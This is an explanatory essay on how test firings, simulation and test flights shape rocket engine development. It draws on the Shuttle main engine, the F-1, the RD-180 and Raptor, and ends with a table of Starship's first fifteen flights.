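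On 4 November another nozzle of the same type broke on only its eighth test. The gauges showed strains too small to explain the break. This time the cause was welding wire made from an alloy with half the required strength. Rocketdyne traced two bad batches to one supplier, reviewed 16,360 welds and found that 3,359 of them used wire from the suspect batches.

A superhuman designer might have avoided the May failure by making the pipe stronger, but without measuring the shock it would have had to guess how much stronger. Rocketdyne had already switched to a wall more than 60% thicker for other reasons, and the new fatigue model predicted that even that version would last only 80 tests. No designer could have prevented the November failure, because the drawings specified the right wire.

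Some of the answers came from laboratory rigs instead of engine firings. Turbine blades broke in two engines two weeks apart in late 1977. Biggs describes a test programme at four companies, including a machine that spun complete turbine wheels at up to 38,000 revolutions per minute. The tests showed that blades meant to have a little play had locked in place, which led to fatigue cracks. These rig tests are still physical, but engineers can run them without using an engine or a test stand.

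Biggs gives the length of six stoppages after major failures:

| Date | What failed | Days until firing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | Oxygen turbopump | 34 |
| September 1977 | Oxygen turbopump | 18 |
| July 1978 | Oxygen turbopump | 24 |
| December 1978 | Main oxygen valve | 33 |
| May 1979 | Nozzle fuel pipe | 8 |
| July 1979 | Main fuel valve | 10 |

They add up to 127 days, about 6% of the time between the first test and the first flight. Not all of those days were spent on the failures. The 24 days in 1978 overlapped with changes to another engine's injectors. During those changes, the crew also had to remove a rag of about one square foot from inside the engine, which they did by heating the engine and feeding in oxygen to burn the rag out.

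Diagnosing these six failures instantly would therefore have saved at most about four months in restarting. The larger delays came from the start sequence and the pump whirl, which together took up most of the 20 months before an engine reached full power. Until engineers solved these two problems, they could not test anything beyond them. A designer that avoided both from the beginning would have saved far more time than one that only diagnosed each failure quickly.

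Firings grew much longer once the worst faults were gone. No engine ran at full rated power for a full flight duration until 10 May 1978, nearly three years after the first test. According to NASA, the programme had made 394 firings totalling more than 34,000 seconds by the end of that year, an average of about 86 seconds each. The 332 firings between then and the first flight averaged about 230 seconds and made up more than two-thirds of the total firing time.

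### Firings and flight success

Engineers often justify long test campaigns by arguing that more firings make an engine more reliable in flight. Rahman gives flight records for six engines with more than 700 firings, and all six succeeded at least 97.7% of the time. Results varied more among the 15 engines with fewer than 350 firings and a known flight record. Nine had perfect records, but four succeeded less than 90% of the time.

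The exceptions make it hard to turn this into a rule. Engineers fired the RD-180, the LE-7 and the RL10B-2 for a total of about 4.3 hours each, but the RD-180 had a perfect flight record, while the LE-7 succeeded 88% of the time and the RL10B-2 only half the time. The RD-180 also had the fewest firings, and the LE-7 had nearly three times as many as the RD-180.

Some of these percentages probably come from only a few flights. One failure in eight flights gives roughly 88%, and one in two gives 50%. The RD-180 finished qualification in 1999, only two years before Emdee's surveys, so its perfect record was also weak evidence. One more success or failure could have changed the comparison considerably.

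There is also reason to doubt that the firings themselves explain the difference. The F-1, the J-2 and the Shuttle engine all carried astronauts, and a programme that runs thousands of firings for the crew's safety is likely to take more care over manufacturing too. But an engine with many faults needs extra firings to find and fix them, which would make heavy testing look less useful than it is. The survey's results are consistent with the view that firings help, with smaller gains as the total grows, but they don't show how many firings a given engine needs.

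The number of firings matters less than what engineers change as a result, because a firing improves the design only if it exposes a problem that they then correct. Firings that go well add confidence, which a programme also needs, but they don't improve the design.

### Engines that inherit their tests

The RD-180 is less of an exception if we count the development of its four-chamber ancestor, the RD-171, which took ten years and about 275 firings. The two-chamber RD-180 took three years and 95 firings to develop for the Atlas III, and adapting it for the Atlas V took one year and 24 more. Its designers could reuse the basic cycle, the materials and much of the experience of starting and running such an engine, and the old firings were still evidence for whatever they left unchanged.

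Later versions of the RL10, a small American upper-stage engine, also needed fewer firings. The original needed 707, the RL10A-4 needed 111, and the closely related RL10A-4-1 needed 47. In Japan, the LE-5 needed 322 firings and its successor, the LE-5A, needed 118.

But it's easy to overrate evidence from earlier engines. The LE-5A had a flight success rate of 86%, against 100% for its predecessor, the LE-5. The RL10B-2, which had the worst record on the list, also came from a long line of successful engines. It had to burn for up to 700 seconds, compared with 400 for the RL10A-4, so the earlier tests didn't cover everything it had to do.

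Raising an engine's thrust can erase much of the benefit of starting from an existing design, because it puts more stress on parts that haven't changed. The H-1, which powered the first stage of the earlier Saturn rockets, needed only 85 firings in its first version. The next two versions, each with more thrust, needed 1,100 and 1,700. Van Hooser reports that engineers judged 147 design changes necessary to raise the Shuttle engine's power to 109% of its rated level.

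An AI that designs very quickly can design a completely new engine almost as easily as it can modify an old one. The new engine may perform better, but some of the evidence from testing the old one no longer applies. If testing is the slow step, a superhuman designer might do better to change as little as possible, even when it can see a more elegant design.

### Raptor

SpaceX fires its engines far more often than the Shuttle programme did. Starship's Raptor engine burns methane and oxygen and, like the Shuttle engine, sends its propellants through preburners before the main chamber. Alcantarilla Romera's *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor* reports 24 Raptor firings in one week of August 2025 at the company's Texas test site. That week SpaceX also extended the longest burn on one stand from 152 seconds to 180 and then 201.

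Outside observers of the site, not SpaceX, reported the figure of 24. About five weeks later, NASASpaceflight counted only eight Raptor firings in a week. One lasted 354 seconds, about as long as any flight requires. Another ended in an explosion after 40 seconds, and that stand was idle for the rest of the week.

SpaceX could match the Shuttle engine's 726 firings in 30 weeks at 24 firings a week, or in about 21 months at eight a week. Either is much quicker than the six years the Shuttle engine took, but the weekly counts mix two versions of Raptor and probably include acceptance tests of new production engines. We also can't tell from them how many firings led to a design change.

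The observers have also seen SpaceX start one engine many times in quick succession. Alcantarilla Romera describes 13 starts in a row during the August week. Wccftech's *SpaceX Rapid Fires Raptor Rocket Engine For 34 Quick & Stunning Runs* describes local footage from some months earlier that showed 34 starts in less than ten minutes, with five more about an hour before. By comparison, the Shuttle engineers took 35 weeks to reach minimum power once. But nobody can redesign an engine in the few seconds between starts, so all 34 belong to a single round. These starts give engineers a lot of data on ignition and how it varies, but the engineers can use it only in the next round.

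The first full-size Raptor, which SpaceX began testing on 3 February 2019, is a better comparison with the Shuttle engine. Elon Musk estimated that engineers lit its main chamber about six times in the first week (Teslarati, 2019). Teslarati reports that by the end of that week the engine had exceeded 90% of its thrust, in firings of one to ten seconds. The Shuttle engine needed 95 tests to reach full power.

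Several things could explain the gap. SpaceX had been testing Raptor components since 2014 and a smaller Raptor since 2016, while the Shuttle programme had largely given up on component tests. SpaceX's engineers also had four more decades of published experience and far better computers. This supports the view that knowledge can replace many firings, at least when the task is to get an engine running.

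Raptor reached high thrust in a week, but more than six years later SpaceX was still firing the engines every week and breaking some. In spring 2026 a Raptor 3, the latest version, blew up on a test stand. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Starship Engine Test Is Successful In Every Way* points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether SpaceX had deliberately pushed it to destruction. SpaceX also doesn't seem to have published a recent total of Raptor firings or firing time, so outsiders can't place Raptor properly in Rahman's table.

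Raptor 3 first flew on 22 May 2026. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises epic Super Heavy Starship launch* (2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early on the way up. The other 37, about 95%, kept running. More engines failed to run properly when the booster tried to fly back. One flight is too little to judge an engine by, and a problem in the vehicle's plumbing can also cause an early shutdown.

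Small failure rates matter more with so many engines. If each engine had the J-2's success rate of 97.7%, and failures were independent, all 33 would work on only 46% of flights. At the Shuttle engine's 99.7%, all 33 would work on 91% of flights. Starship can lose an engine and carry on, as it did in May, when the upper stage burned its other five for longer to compensate.

Firing engines one at a time can't show how they behave together, so SpaceX also fires complete stages. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15 test*, reports that on 27 October 2026 the company fired all six engines of the upper stage for Starship's 15th test flight, having already fired the booster.

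## How far simulation can replace firings and flights

Engineers could in principle have predicted by calculation some of the faults that firings exposed in the Shuttle engine. The fuel pump's whirl, for instance, follows from the stiffness of the rotor and the forces acting on it. If a superhuman designer could simulate a whole engine accurately, it could fix such faults before anyone built the engine, and the programme would need fewer rounds of testing. The reduction depends on which faults a simulation can reproduce, and on how engineers can know that the simulation is right without firing the engine.

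### What a simulation computes

To simulate an engine, engineers divide the space inside it into a great many small cells. The computer stores the pressure, temperature, velocity and chemical make-up of the fluid in each cell. It works out how much mass, momentum and energy passes between neighbouring cells during a time step, often less than a millionth of a second, then updates every cell and repeats the calculation for the next step. Other programs use the resulting pressures and temperatures to calculate how the metal heats up, stretches and vibrates.

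A re-entry simulation does the same for the air around a vehicle. A spacecraft returning from orbit pushes a shock wave ahead of it, and the air behind the shock gets hot enough that its molecules break apart. The program calculates how much heat reaches each part of the surface. The amount depends on where the smooth flow near the surface turns turbulent and on how many of the resulting atoms recombine on the heat shield, which releases more heat.

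Turbulence makes these calculations expensive. A turbulent flow contains swirls called eddies. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, down to a size at which the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, smooths them out. The range of sizes depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × size / viscosity

Engineers can treat the eddies at three levels of detail:

- Direct numerical simulation uses cells small enough to follow every eddy, so it needs no model of turbulence.
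- Large-eddy simulation follows the large eddies and uses a formula for the effect of those too small for the cells.
- Averaged equations give only the average flow, and a formula fitted to experiments stands in for all the eddies. This is by far the cheapest level, and engineers use it for much everyday design work.

In a turbulent flow, the largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times the size of the smallest, where Re is the Reynolds number. A direct simulation has to resolve eddies of every size in three dimensions, so the number of cells grows as Re^(9/4). Smaller cells also need shorter time steps, so the total computation grows as about Re³. Doubling the Reynolds number therefore takes about eight times as much computation, or nearly ten times by the estimate in *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014).

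Large-eddy simulation still takes a lot of computation at high Reynolds numbers if it has to follow the small eddies near a wall. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) estimates how much computation is needed for flow along a flat plate. A tenfold rise in Reynolds number multiplies the computation by about 810 for a direct simulation and about 520 for a large-eddy simulation that resolves the flow near the wall. If a formula approximates the flow near the wall instead, the factor is only 14, but the formula's accuracy then limits the accuracy of the result.

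### Why nobody can compute a full-size chamber directly

For example, the chamber of the F-1, the Saturn V's first-stage engine, was about 1 metre across at the injector and took in 2,526 kilograms of propellant per second, according to *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993). If we assume a viscosity of 0.0001 pascal-seconds for the hot gas, the Reynolds number is about 32 million. The smallest eddies would then be about 2.3 micrometres across, and a direct simulation would need roughly 80 quadrillion cells (8 × 10¹⁶).

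In *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest publicly known flow simulation of this kind. It had more than 100 trillion grid points and ran on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Simulating the F-1 chamber would take nearly 800 times as many points. A sound wave crosses a 2.3-micrometre cell in about two billionths of a second, so simulating a tenth of a second would take some 50 million steps. At an assumed 10,000 operations per cell per step, a computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 1,300 years.

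This simple estimate is probably too pessimistic about the turbulence, because the eddies in a real chamber are slower than the main flow and the cells needn't be equally small everywhere. A formula for pipes in *Large Eddy Simulations of Turbulent Pipe Flows At Moderate-To-High Reynolds Numbers* (2022) gives about 70 trillion cells at the same Reynolds number. Today's largest machines could hold that many, but one run might take six weeks at perfect efficiency, and real programs are far less efficient.

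A rocket chamber is much harder to simulate than a smooth pipe full of gas, because thousands of jets of liquid break up into droplets and burn in thin flames. *Scalings and simulation requirements in two-phase flows* (2025) derives the extra resolution needed when a flow contains droplets, whose surfaces can be harder to resolve than the eddies. The program must also track dozens of chemical species in every grid cell.

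Large-eddy simulation of a full-size chamber also takes too much computing time for design work. In *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations*, Gatza and Huang (2026) estimate that a detailed simulation of a small engine with dozens of injectors takes more than a billion processor-hours, and one of a full-size engine with hundreds of injectors takes more than ten billion. Ten billion processor-hours is about 14 months on a million processors, and designers would need many such runs to compare shapes and operating conditions.

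Computing power is nevertheless the limit a superhuman designer is most likely to overcome. Yang and Griffin calculate that if computing power doubles every two years, direct simulation will be as feasible in about 13 years as wall-resolving large-eddy simulation is today. Better mathematics can shorten that time. Wilfong and colleagues cut their run time by a factor of four by treating shock waves differently, and an AI system might find many more such improvements.

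### Combustion instability

Combustion instability is a hard test for simulation because it depends on turbulence, chemistry, droplets and sound all at once. A pressure wave in the chamber disturbs the spray and the flames, so the rate at which they release heat rises and falls. If the extra heat arrives while the pressure is high, it strengthens the wave, which disturbs the flames even more. Lord Rayleigh described the condition in the nineteenth century. Over one cycle, the wave gains energy if

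∫ p′ q′ dt > 0

where p′ is the change in pressure and q′ the change in heat release. The wave grows if this gain is larger than the energy it loses through the nozzle and at the walls.

The pitch of the wave is fairly easy to estimate. For a wave that sloshes from side to side in a round chamber, the frequency is about 0.59 times the speed of sound divided by the diameter, or roughly 700 cycles per second for the F-1. Engineers measured about 540 with one of the early injectors. Cooler gas and unburnt droplets near the injector slow sound down, which probably explains much of the difference. Predicting whether the wave will grow is much harder, because growth depends on small differences in timing between the pressure and the heat. *Data-driven stability analysis in a multi-element supercritical Liquid Oxygen-methane combustor* (Bhattacharya, Sharma and De, 2025) reports that even a small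 drop in the fuel's temperature can make a stable chamber unstable, and that no reliable tool exists for predicting the instability early.

The F-1's developers met the problem as soon as they began full-scale injector tests. Oefelein and Yang report 44 tests between January 1959 and May 1960. In 20 of them, the pressure began to oscillate without any outside trigger, with swings well above the chamber's average pressure, and burning gas eroded the face of the injector. After more failures, a programme called Project First ran about 2,000 full-scale tests between October 1962 and September 1966, or nearly ten a week. The engine's whole development included roughly 3,200 full-scale tests. This is more than the 2,805 firings in Rahman's list, probably because it includes tests of injectors and thrust chambers without a complete engine.

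The engineers tried 14 basic patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are metal walls that stick out from the injector and block sideways movement of the gas. More than 90% of the tests used one pattern or its variants with a single baffle arrangement, so most of the work went into adjusting one promising design.

They also found a way to learn more from each firing. An engine might fire without instability only because nothing had set it off that day. So they exploded a charge of 13.5 grains of powder, a little under a gram, at the side of the chamber within about a second of the engine reaching full operation. The blast caused a pressure jump about as large as the chamber's average pressure, and they measured how long the wave took to die away, which would happen quickly in a stable design.

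With the original baffled injector, the waves did not die away. The engineers widened its fuel holes from 4.04 to 7.14 millimetres, which slowed the fuel from 46 to 16 metres per second and produced larger drops that burned further from the injector. The waves then lasted 420 milliseconds on average, though this varied greatly from test to test. Widening the holes again, to 8.89 millimetres, reduced the average to 200 milliseconds. But the larger holes made the engine less efficient and caused a new kind of pulse that could restart the oscillation.

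Other remedies had drawbacks too. In 25 tests with a specially shaped ring around the edge of the injector, every wave died away within 20 milliseconds, but the ring reduced performance too much. Baffles weakened oscillations, but in the early injectors they also made them start more often. By June 1963 the engineers had a design that ran for 11,040 seconds without a spontaneous instability and took an average of 108 milliseconds to recover from the charges, though it still didn't recover consistently. A later change improved both stability and performance but caused a faint "buzz" at 500 cycles per second.

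The finished design worked. NASA reports that 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets between 1967 and 1973 without any combustion instability.

A superhuman designer wouldn't have to repeat all 2,000 tests, because it could start from what engineers learned from them about baffles, drop sizes and fuel speeds. Oefelein and Yang collected the records in a database for this purpose. In 1993 they still considered full-scale test data the largest and most reliable source of information for designers. During Project First, engineers avoided some full-scale tests by using smaller rigs, including a slice of the chamber that ran at nearly full pressure.

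### What recent simulations get right

Large-eddy simulation can now reproduce instabilities observed in small test chambers. *Investigation of injector-coupled combustion dynamics in a methane-oxygen combustor* (2024) lists several successes and describes more than a decade of experiments at Purdue University that supplied data for building such models. Several of the comparisons between simulation and experiment use a single-injector Purdue combustor that oscillates without external forcing.

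*Impact of Fuel Injection Temperature Dynamics* (2025) tests its method against this combustor. The simulated pressure swung by 5 bar, or about 30% of the average. The main frequency and size of the swings agreed satisfactorily with the experiment, but the simulation underpredicted the highest pressures, which a designer needs to know to judge whether the chamber will survive.

The researchers also knew beforehand that this combustor was unstable. Reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one, because the modeller can use the known result to work out which effects the simulation must include. A series of predictions for new, full-size chambers, published before anyone fired the chambers, would be more convincing evidence, provided that failed predictions were reported as well as successful ones.

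Chambers with many injectors are harder still to simulate, because their flames affect one another. Gatza and Huang simulated a row of seven injectors and then shut off the fuel to one or two of them, as a blockage or stuck valve might. The main oscillations became slower and stronger, and another appeared at about 5,500 cycles per second. This experiment would be hard to do safely on a real engine. However, the simulation was two-dimensional, used gaseous propellants, and had about a tenth of the F-1's pressure. Gatza and Huang used it to test a faster method of calculation and didn't compare it with a firing. Next, they plan to simulate a three-dimensional chamber with nine injectors, for which measurements exist.

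### Errors that faster computers don't remove

Some simulation errors shrink as computers get faster. Engineers can use smaller grid cells and shorter time steps, replace an averaged turbulence model with a simulation that resolves the large eddies, and run a thousand cases instead of ten. With enough computing power, these errors would almost disappear.

Other errors come from the simulation's inputs, such as material properties. Murphy and colleagues warn that the strength of 3D-printed metal is very sensitive to the machine and the build plan, and can vary with direction. They want engineers to print samples by the same process as the flight parts and measure strength, fatigue and resistance to cracking in each direction. Designers cannot reliably calculate these properties from a drawing, but breaking small samples is quick compared with firing an engine, and a laboratory can test many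 at once.

A simulation normally models the engine as drawn, but every engine off the production line is slightly different. If engineers have measured how much each dimension varies, a computer can try thousands of combinations and find the dangerous ones. It can't do this for a variation that nobody has thought of. The wrong welding wire in a Shuttle nozzle was such a variation, and the rough printed walls in LEAP 71's first engine probably were too.

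A simulation also needs boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the edges of the simulated region. Engineers got these wrong for the Shuttle nozzle that broke in May 1979. In combustion simulations, boundary conditions can determine whether an instability appears. *Direct Numerical Simulation of Thermoacoustically Unstable Flames* (2026) explains that many flame simulations let sound escape at the edges instead of reflecting it, which prevents the feedback that drives the instability. It also cites a study in which adding the exhaust flow downstream greatly changed both the flame and the sound.

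Finally, the equations may leave out something important. Several popular combustion programs assume that the gas moves much more slowly than sound, which makes them faster but removes the pressure waves that an instability needs. A better computer would make the simulation more detailed, but the simulated flame still couldn't become unstable. The programmers know about this omission, but it is worse when nobody knows what is missing, as happened with the heat shield of NASA's Curiosity rover. NASA had used the same material on its earlier Mars landers, but samples of it failed in 2007 when engineers exposed them to the conditions expected for the heavier rover, so NASA switched to another material.

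A superhuman designer could deal with some of this uncertainty without measuring anything. It could look for designs that work for every plausible strength, load and surface roughness, and it could notice missing physics that human engineers overlook. But an engine that tolerates a wider range of possibilities has to be stronger, which would make it heavier and reduce its performance. The designer would also have to know how wide the range is.

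### How engineers decide whether to trust a simulation

Engineers check a simulation in two ways. The first, verification, is testing whether the program solves its equations correctly, either by using smaller cells or by running problems with known answers. They also have to check that they chose the right equations, which is called validation. Better software can greatly speed up verification, but validation requires measurements of real hardware.

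A method published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers makes this more exact. It starts with E, the difference between the simulated and measured values. It then combines the uncertainty from the numerical solution, from the inputs and from the measurement:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_meas²)

If E is the difference between a simulation's prediction and a measurement, and u is the combined uncertainty in that difference, the model's own error probably lies between E − u and E + u. For example, if a simulation predicts 10% more heat than a sensor records, and the three uncertainties are 2%, 6% and 5%, then u is 8.1% and the model probably overestimates the heat by between 2% and 18%. A perfect computer would remove the 2% numerical uncertainty, but u would fall only to 7.8%. Engineers would need better input data or a better sensor to estimate the model's error much more precisely.

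A validated model can still fail in conditions that its tests didn't cover. In January 2003, a piece of foam from the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Its tests had used foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated that this piece was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later fired foam at a real wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

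NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the accident. It requires people who present simulation results for important decisions to say how uncertain the results are and whether they used the model outside its tested range. They also grade the model's credibility from 0 to 4 on several scales. In the 2008 edition, a model gets the highest grade for validation only if its results agree with data from the real system. Agreement with a relevant experiment gets the next grade down. The standard doesn't set a minimum grade, so managers may rely on a model with a low one, but they have to know that they are doing so.

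Under Murphy and colleagues' standard for engines, simulation can guide the early design and show whether that design is likely to pass its tests. In certain cases it can also verify a requirement without a test, especially for flight conditions that nobody can reproduce on the ground. They want engineers to check simulations used this way against test data first, and to extrapolate as little as possible.

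This removes few tests. Their list of what a programme must verify has 45 entries, and only two, cold-flow tests and climatic tests, need no engine at the verification stage. For those two, earlier development work or analysis may be enough. The other 43 need between one and four engines each. Even the computer model of the engine's steady performance needs data from at least four engines. Where better analysis saves development tests, a programme can use the gain to make its engine more reliable for the same cost or to reach the same reliability with less testing.

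### AI surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast approximation to a slow simulation. Engineers run the full simulation on a set of examples and train a neural network, or another kind of model, to reproduce the results. They can then use the surrogate to evaluate many designs in the time the full simulation takes for one.

*Accelerating Bayesian inverse design in computational fluid dynamics using neural operators* (2026) describes a network that takes the shape of a nozzle and predicts the speed of the gas throughout it. This helps in working backwards from a desired flow to the shape that would produce it, which takes many trials. The network's errors were small over most of the nozzle but grew where the width changed quickly and around the shock wave, where small changes of shape also have the largest effect. The paper reports accurate results for shapes like those in the training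 data, but this doesn't prove that the final answer is unbiased, so it also compares designs found with the network against those found with the full simulation.

Surrogates are less dependable outside their training data. *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* (Shateri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of everything from single chemical reactions to whole engines. It finds high accuracy and large speed-ups in many studies, but also errors in extrapolation and poor transfer from one fuel or set of conditions to another. Only a minority of the studies report full error figures across several test facilities and operating conditions, so the field's overall performance is hard to judge. When a network runs inside a larger simulation, its small errors can also feed into the next step and build up until the calculation fails.

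Gatza and Huang mention similar weaknesses, and add that a network may break basic laws such as the conservation of mass. Their method keeps the physical equations but solves them with far fewer variables. They trained separate models for the injectors and the downstream chamber, each on a tenth of a millisecond of simulated flow. They then joined the models to simulate 20 milliseconds in the seven-injector chamber. The combined model ran 7.7 times as fast as the full simulation and matched it well, even with injectors shut off or with the recesses of two injectors lengthened by 50%.

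That speed-up would reduce ten billion processor-hours to 1.3 billion, which is still too many for everyday design. The larger gain may be that engineers can train the surrogate on detailed simulations of only small pieces of the chamber. But because the surrogate is trained on simulations, it also learns their errors. The seven-injector results are good evidence that the surrogate can replace the detailed simulation, but no one has yet shown that either can replace a firing of that chamber.

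A more modest use of neural networks is to decide which simulations to run. Bhattacharya and colleagues used 0.06-second pressure records from a large-eddy simulation to train a small network that takes little computation to set up. Its prediction errors distinguished stable from unstable operation with little data, while two other methods they tried did not. Engineers could use it to map the safe range of a design with fewer computationally demanding simulations. On real engines, many existing networks recognise an instability only after it has started, and they often fail on chambers they were not trained on.

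### Where simulation has replaced tests

The case for replacing physical tests with simulation is strongest when a test is impossible or very limited. On Starship's booster, for example, exhaust plumes from the closely packed engines can push hot gas back up against the base. Wilfong and colleagues point out that this heating changes with altitude and steering, and argue that only simulation can show it in detail across the whole range. Earlier simulations covered at most seven engines. *Shocks without shock capturing* (2026) describes a simulation of 33 engines with 3.3 trillion cells. There are 600 cells across each nozzle outlet, or about one every 2 millimetres for a nozzle the size of Raptor's. Wilfong and colleagues model the exhaust as a single ideal gas with no chemical reactions, so engineers would need flight data before relying on exact temperatures. Flights have also exposed faults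 in Starship that have little to do with its exhaust.

Aircraft makers have replaced many wind-tunnel tests with simulation. Boeing engineers have said that they tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. They could test fewer because airliners of similar shape had flown for decades, and each one had supplied measurements for checking the simulations. US certification rules require a manufacturer to prove an aircraft's strength by testing unless experience has shown that its method of analysis is reliable for that kind of structure.

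The 787 also shows that analysis can miss problems when a design moves away from that experience. Its wings and body were largely carbon fibre instead of aluminium. In a ground test in May 2009, loads where the wings join the body damaged the structure in a way that Boeing's analysis had not predicted. Boeing reinforced the joint, and the first flight slipped from June to December. Although fewer wind-tunnel tests had made the wing cheaper to design, flight testing and certification still took another 20 months after the first flight.

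Nuclear weapons are the most impressive case of simulation replacing full tests. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since assessed the condition of ageing warheads each year with the help of some of the world's largest computers. They also still do physical experiments, such as filming mock weapons with X-rays as they implode and firing powerful lasers at small targets to reach extreme temperatures and pressures.

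Using simulation in place of nuclear tests relies on 1,054 earlier tests, and on warheads whose designs were already tested in them. The task is mostly to judge whether ageing or small changes have made a proven design less reliable, which is easier than proving a new one. In 2007, officials choosing between two proposals for a replacement warhead preferred the one closer to a tested design, partly because they expected to certify it without another nuclear test. Congress later ended the project.

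Rocket developers can use the same approach when a new engine closely resembles one with a long record of firings, as the RD-180 resembled the RD-171. A superhuman designer could probably take this further than human engineers have, because it could learn from old test records exactly where each model had been accurate. A new propellant or alloy would still need new measurements.

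## Test flights: what Starship and Falcon show about learning by flying

However much developers simulate and test a new rocket, it meets some conditions for the first time in flight. They can analyse those conditions for years and add margin where they are unsure, or they can launch an uncrewed vehicle early, expect to lose it, and use the measurements to change the next one. SpaceX has mostly chosen to fly early, first with its small Falcon 1 rocket and now with Starship. Each flight is then the test step of a round.

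### Conditions that are hard to create on the ground

The third Falcon 1 failed in August 2008 because its spent booster hit the upper stage just after they separated. The booster's new engine still held gas at about 10 pounds per square inch after shutdown, and in near-vacuum that gas produced enough thrust to push the booster forward. The thrust wasn't noticeable on a test stand because air pressure at sea level is nearly 15 pounds per square inch. SpaceX lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the next Falcon 1 reached orbit 56 days after the failure. The physics isn't difficult, and a superhuman designer would very likely have seen the problem before launch.

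Re-entry is harder to predict. A vehicle in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, so each kilogram of it carries

½ × (7,800 m/s)² ≈ 30 million joules

Each kilogram of a spacecraft returning from low Earth orbit has about seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat as the vehicle slows down, though most of the heat goes into the air. Engineers test pieces of heat shield in arc jets, which use an electric arc to heat a stream of gas. No arc jet is big enough to test a whole Starship, with its moving flaps and the gaps between its thousands of tiles.

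Small samples can also mislead. NASA's Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed flight around the Moon in December 2022 with charred material missing from more than 100 places on its heat shield. Two years later, after 121 further heating tests, NASA announced that gas had formed inside the material and cracked it because it couldn't escape. Earlier arc-jet tests had missed the fault because they heated samples more strongly than the flight did, which made the char porous enough to let the gas out.

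Propellant behaves differently in orbit because almost nothing holds it at the bottom of the tank. It drifts, and gas can get into the pipes that feed the engines. Engineers compare the effects of acceleration and surface tension with the Bond number:

Bo = ρaL² / σ

Here ρ is the liquid's density, a the acceleration acting on it, L the size of the tank and σ the surface tension. A small model can behave like the real tank only if its Bond number is the same. In a drifting spacecraft, the acceleration might be a millionth of Earth's gravity. A model on the ground with the same liquid would then have to be a thousandth of the real size, because L is squared. Starship's tanks are 9 metres wide, so the model would be 9 millimetres wide, and at that size friction and heat flow would not match the real tank. Drop towers and aircraft can provide weightlessness for larger models, but only for about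 5 seconds at a time in a tower and 20 seconds in an aircraft.

Starship needs to control drifting propellant to restart its engines in orbit, and later to refuel one vehicle from another. Financial Express' *$15 Billion space bet* quotes former SpaceX vice-president Hans Koenigsmann calling refuelling "probably the last big challenge".

### Starship's first 15 flights

Starship consists of the Super Heavy booster and an upper stage that SpaceX calls the ship. SpaceX intends to reuse both, catching each with mechanical arms on the launch tower.

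SpaceX began with the ship alone, flying five prototypes to about 10 kilometres between December 2020 and May 2021 and trying to land them. The first four exploded, one of them several minutes after touching down. The fifth, SN15, landed 147 days after the first flight. SpaceX's list of changes, quoted in Scientific American, included new flight electronics, different propellant plumbing near the engines and a new version of Raptor. SpaceX never flew the three prototypes numbered between SN11 and SN15, because their design was already out of date. These flights let SpaceX practise landing before it had a working booster or heat shield.

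The full rocket first flew in April 2023. In this table, "days" is the time since the previous flight.

| Flight | Date | Days | Furthest point reached | Main failure | What SpaceX changed or did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 Apr 2023 | – | 39 km up, stages still joined | Engines failed and steering was lost | Electric engine steering, water-cooled pad, new separation method |
| 2 | 18 Nov 2023 | 212 | Late in the ship's ascent | Booster exploded after separation; ship caught fire | Better propellant filters, more fire protection |
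| 3 | 14 Mar 2024 | 117 | Start of re-entry | Ship rolled out of control | More roll thrusters |
| 4 | 6 Jun 2024 | 84 | Both stages reached the sea under control | Heat badly damaged a flap | New tiles with a backup layer underneath |
| 5 | 13 Oct 2024 | 129 | Tower caught booster; ship reached its target | Heat damaged a flap again | Left tiles off parts of the next ship as a test |
| 6 | 19 Nov 2024 | 37 | Ship restarted an engine in space and reached its target | Launch damaged the tower, so the booster diverted to sea | Protected the tower's sensors; introduced Version 2 ship |
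| 7 | 16 Jan 2025 | 58 | Late in the ship's ascent; tower caught booster | Ship leaked propellant and burned | Changed fuel lines and thrust, added vents |
| 8 | 6 Mar 2025 | 49 | Late in the ship's ascent; tower caught booster | An engine on the ship failed | Tighter engine joints, nitrogen to clear leaks |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | 82 | Ship finished its ascent burn | Fuel leaked and the ship lost control; booster broke up | Redesigned a part of the fuel tank |
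| 10 | 26 Aug 2025 | 91 | Ship came through re-entry to its target | Damage around the ship's engines | Heat-resistant felt around most tiles |
| 11 | 13 Oct 2025 | 48 | Ship came through re-entry to its target | None serious | Introduced Version 3 and a new pad |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | 221 | Ship came through re-entry to its target | Too few booster engines restarted for the return | Return burn worked on the next flight |
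| 13 | 24 Jul 2026 | 63 | Ship stayed intact after splashdown | Booster's landing burn failed | Next booster reached the sea under control |
| 14 | 28 Sep 2026 | 66 | First orbit, with 26 working satellites | One ship engine shut down early | Planned a longer flight and a catch |
| 15 | 13 Nov 2026 | 46 | Tower caught the ship after 22.5 hours | Booster ran short of fuel and was lost | Plans earlier engine cut-off and better engines |

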